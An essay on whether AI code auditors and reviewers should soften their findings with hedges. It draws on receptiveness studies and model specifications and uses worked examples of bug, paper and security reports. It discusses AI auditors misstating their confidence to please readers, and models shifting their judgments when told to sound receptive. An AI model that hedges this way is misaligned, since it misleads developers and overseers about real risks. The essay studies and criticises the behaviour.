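A paired test can show that an auditor states the same confidence to everyone, but not that anyone takes it into account. If a developer stops reading at the first blunt sentence, they never see an accurate "90%" in the third. People who favour softening can therefore accept that a hedge loses information and still argue that the loss is worthwhile.

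### Why a softer claim might work better

The best evidence for softening comes from research on conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that detects it in text. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also taught writers a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm, and readers found the resulting messages more persuasive.

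On Wikipedia, as in code review, strangers correct one another's work in writing. In an interview carried by DailyGood, Minson says that hedges such as "maybe" and "perhaps" leave the message unchanged but express it with "a little less dogmatism", so people are "less tempted to counter-argue".

Harsh reviews may also harm a team over time. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, list unconstructive feedback among the habits that erode code quality and make reviews less effective. They draw this from earlier work and don't measure the effect of harshness themselves, but a developer who felt humiliated by one review might plausibly avoid the next.

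Hedging could get more bug reports read and still lead developers to act on fewer real bugs. Suppose developers read 60% of blunt reports and 90% of hedged ones, and accept reports of real bugs at the rates people accepted correct moves in the puzzle study, which were 87% without a hedge and 49% with one. They would then act on 52% of the real bugs reported bluntly (0.60 × 0.87) and 44% of those reported with a hedge (0.90 × 0.49). At these acceptance rates, even if developers read every hedged report, hedging would lead them to act on more real bugs only if they read fewer than 56% of blunt reports.

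If developers had time to check everything they read, they would instead find 90% of the bugs reported with hedges and only 60% of those reported bluntly, and it would hardly matter that the hedges understated the probability. Softening is therefore easiest to defend when checks are quick and the main danger is that nobody opens the report.

### What the receptiveness study measured

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, published in September 2026, applies this research to language models. The researchers had a model rate each text from 0 to 4 on ten features, then weighted the features to fit people's ratings of 2,860 texts. Each point of hedging raises the receptiveness score by 0.107, while each point of explicit disagreement lowers it by 0.084. An auditor that adds "possibly" to a finding therefore gets a higher receptiveness score whether it is 55% or 95% sure of the finding.

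In one of the study's highest-scoring examples, Llama 4 Scout told someone who had snapped at a charity collector, "you might have been a bit too mean". The reader can't tell whether the hedging expresses uncertainty or politeness.

In the main experiment, 200 Americans read posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. For each post, participants compared a reply that blamed the writer with a more receptive version that reached the same verdict:

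| Original reply | Gain in rated quality (7-point scale) | Expected the writer to listen more to the receptive version (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Written by a model | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The second measure is a prediction. The people who had asked for advice never saw the replies, so the experiment didn't test whether receptive criticism made them listen or change their behaviour. The receptive versions also acknowledged the writer's perspective and emphasised agreement, so the results don't show how much the hedges contributed.

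The human replies were Reddit comments, some of them very harsh, while the models' original replies were already much more receptive. Participants' preference for the new version was weaker when the original was more receptive. This is good evidence for softening insults, but much weaker evidence for adding hedges to an already polite AI auditor's reports.

The researchers also checked whether rewriting the human comments had changed their verdicts, and found that 97.9% stayed the same. But the model that did the checking was told to ignore differences in hedging, so it could pass a change from "you were in the wrong" to "you might have been in the wrong", even though that could greatly change how likely a reader thinks the claim is.

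Some hedging may have been accurate in this setting. Even when both the top Reddit comment and a model blamed the writer, participants judged the writer not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. Reasonable people disagree about manners and morals, but whether an empty token opens an account is a matter of fact.

### What the hedge costs

If an auditor writes "possibly" even about bugs it is 90% sure of, readers who notice the habit will stop treating the word as a sign of doubt, including when the auditor is unsure.

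*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* raises a related concern, that people who hedge and acknowledge other views may seem less certain, which could encourage opponents to argue more dogmatically. Its experiments mostly ease that worry, because training one person to be receptive made a political opponent more receptive too. But in a political argument, a friendlier reply is a success, and neither side is trying to convey a probability. An error report can get a friendly reply and still fail if the developer misunderstands it and leaves the login check unfixed.

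The harm a hedge does depends only partly on how serious the error is, because people will act on even a small chance of a disaster if acting takes little time or money. The largest losses occur when the error is serious and the response also takes a lot of time or money. In the earlier example of a software release, a "possibly" that hid 90% confidence lost an average of 14 hours. If a flaw would cost an online shop $600,000 and closing to fix it would cost $400,000, the same misreading would cost $140,000 on average, which is probably more than sparing the developer's feelings is worth.

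Critics of softening can add that a human reviewer may hedge to protect a reputation or a working friendship, but an AI auditor has neither of its own. This is a good argument against self-protective hedging. The company that sells the auditor does have a reputation and may prefer a product that never sounds wrong, but that is no reason for the overseer to accept vaguer reports.

An AI critic still has a reason to be tactful, because a public comment that the login check lets anyone in can embarrass the code's author in front of colleagues. Some developers told Newman and colleagues that authors take criticism less personally now that AI writes some of their code, but plenty of code still has an author who cares about it. The critic's tact doesn't have to take the form of doubt, though.

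### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude may frame bad news compassionately and choose what to emphasise, but it should not tell white lies or mislead people, and it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. It should also be calibrated and open about its confidence.

Whether "you may want to double-check this condition" breaks those rules depends partly on the reader. It misleads a new developer who takes it as a casual suggestion, but not a colleague who knows that the auditor always words urgent problems this way. The auditor usually can't know which of them will read it.

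OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version dated 29 October 2026 and organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following social and professional norms. In a bug report, honesty would apply to the 90% figure, and care to how the auditor treats the developer.

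Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should point out consequences the user has overlooked, without making the user's decision for them. A politeness hedge can please the developer now while hiding a probability the developer needs in order to decide.

Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution. He criticises OpenAI for playing down kindness, which he thinks is more than a matter of style. An auditor could follow either document by stating exactly how sure it is of a finding and being kind in what it adds.

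OpenAI's earlier rules show how the reasons for candour and caution can conflict. In an early 2025 version, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wanted the model to act like "a firm sounding board". The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. Hedging a bug report makes the developer less likely to spend time on it, which reduces harm if the report is a false alarm but increases harm if the bug is real.

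Published rules are also only targets, so a security team still has to test the auditor it uses. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with an earlier version of its Spec and reported 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Courtesy outside the probability

A middle position is to let courtesy affect the order of a report, the reasons it gives, what it acknowledges and what help it offers, but not the probability it states. If this courtesy drew as much attention as a hedge without weakening the claim, developers would act on 78% of real bugs (0.90 × 0.87), more than with either the blunt or the hedged reports.

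Research on receptiveness gives some support for replacing hedges with acknowledgement. In the updated algorithm from *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, agreement and acknowledgement have weights of about 0.26, while phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" have weights below 0.05. Hedges count for more in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, but an auditor could still make up for removing them, because reducing hedging from 3 to 0 would lower that score by 0.32 and increasing acknowledgement from 1 to 4 would add 0.39. These weights describe how people rated existing texts, so they don't prove that readers would welcome the change.

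A simple instruction to be more receptive can change the judgment as well as the tone. The researchers behind *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* measured this by describing the same conflict in the first person and in the third. A score of 0.50 means that a model assigned blame equally in both versions, and a higher score means that it favoured the person asking:

| Model | Original | Told to be more receptive | Judged first, then reworded |
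|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

In the last column, each model wrote its reply and then used a separate tool to make it more receptive while keeping the original judgment. Both models' replies became much more receptive, and whom they favoured barely changed. This supports settling the finding before choosing the tone. But the measure covers only who gets the blame, so an auditor would also have to set the finding's probability before rewording it.

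The instruction should name specific courtesies. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound more receptive turn to politeness and formality instead of engaging with the other view. An auditor could begin by stating what the developer was trying to do, which also lets the developer correct any misunderstanding.

Some advice on sounding receptive doesn't suit an error report. A handout from Northwestern University suggests limiting explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". A critic that followed this advice would leave out the part of a finding that the developer can check. It would also gain little, since the updated algorithm gives reasoning words a weight of only −0.004. Pilots rated corrections as more effective when they came with a reason.

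Politeness can mislead even when it leaves the stated probability unchanged. Three paragraphs of praise can make a finding easy to miss. If an AI auditor has already logged in with an empty token, asking "How do you see empty tokens working here?" sounds receptive but hides that result. The auditor should also acknowledge only what is true. If it says it sees why the token check looked safe, it should be able to name the reason.

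### A beginner's first app

Suppose a student who has been programming for three months asks an AI critic to review their first web app, and the critic is 98% sure that the app stores passwords as plain text. The critic could put this gently: "You might want to look into password hashing at some point." An experienced developer would probably recognise that as an instruction. A beginner doesn't know how serious the problem is and can judge it only from the wording, so the hedge misleads beginners most, even though it was meant to help them.

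The critic could write: "Your form and database work together, which is a good start for a first app. One thing needs fixing before anyone else signs up. I'm 98% sure the app saves passwords in readable form, because line 12 writes them straight to the database. Anyone who copied the database could log in as your users. I can walk you through the fix."

Here the praise can come first because nobody else is using the app yet. The critic can also be kind by limiting how much it raises at once. Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. Forty comments about variable names would discourage most beginners, however warmly phrased. The critic can say it has some minor suggestions and offer to share them later, as long as the first report includes the password problem.

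### A disputed paper review

Suppose an AI reviewing a paper is 60% sure that some patients appear in both a diagnostic model's training data and its test data. If they do, the paper's accuracy figures are probably too high. Writing "The authors may wish to clarify the data split" avoids accusing the authors, but the editor doesn't learn what might be wrong or how likely it is.

The reviewer should keep the doubt and make it precise: "I put the chance that some patients are in both sets at 60%, because the two lists share 212 patient numbers." If the authors then explain that each hospital numbers its patients from 1, which could account for the overlap, the reviewer might lower its estimate to 20% and tell the editor why. It can thank the authors and ask for a count of patients who match on hospital as well as number, which would settle the question.

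Reviews also address questions that have no factual answer, such as whether a result is interesting. "In my view, the result is a small advance" is a reasonable way to mark an opinion, and a percentage would add false precision. The reviewer should not use the same phrase about the overlapping patients, because the editor might mistake a possible factual error for a difference of taste.

### An urgent security flaw

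An AI critic should soften its report of the login bypass least. If the site is live and an empty token may open any customer's account, the report should begin with the action: "We need to block empty tokens at the gateway now. There is a 90% chance that anyone can use one to log in to any customer's account. I have attached the request that worked on the test server and a two-line rule that blocks it."

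The report is still courteous. "We need to" presents the problem as a shared one, the test request lets the team verify the claim, and the two-line rule saves them work. The auditor leaves out who wrote the check because the team doesn't need to know that to block the attack. The auditor can also send the report privately to the people on call, which protects the developer from public embarrassment and avoids telling attackers about the flaw. The auditor can praise the rest of the module once the site is safe.

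A team annoyed by an auditor's tone might still act on its report. But if the auditor's last ten urgent reports were false alarms, the team may ignore this one however well it is worded. The auditor should then lower its stated probabilities to match its record, because a softer tone would not make its warnings more reliable.

### When a plain statement is rude

Removing every hedge would work better in some languages than in others. In Japanese, a bare assertion can sound presumptuous, and speakers often end a sentence with *to omoimasu* ("I think") even when they are sure. An auditor that dropped the phrase to seem precise could offend a reader who would have accepted the same finding with it.

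The auditor can keep the polite ending *to omoimasu* ("I think") and put "90%" in the same sentence. If it uses the phrase for every finding, whether it is 30% or 90% sure, the phrase satisfies convention and the number conveys the confidence. But readers may take the phrase for extra doubt if the auditor adds it only when the developer is senior or the mistake is embarrassing.

Translating the Japanese sentence ending *to omoimasu* as "I think" every time could make a confident report sound unsure in English, and translating a blunt English report word for word could make it sound rude in Japanese. A company can test the ending by showing Japanese readers the same finding with and without it, keeping "90%" in both versions, and asking how likely they think the bug is. If the ending lowers their estimates, the auditor could try opening the report with a short apology instead.
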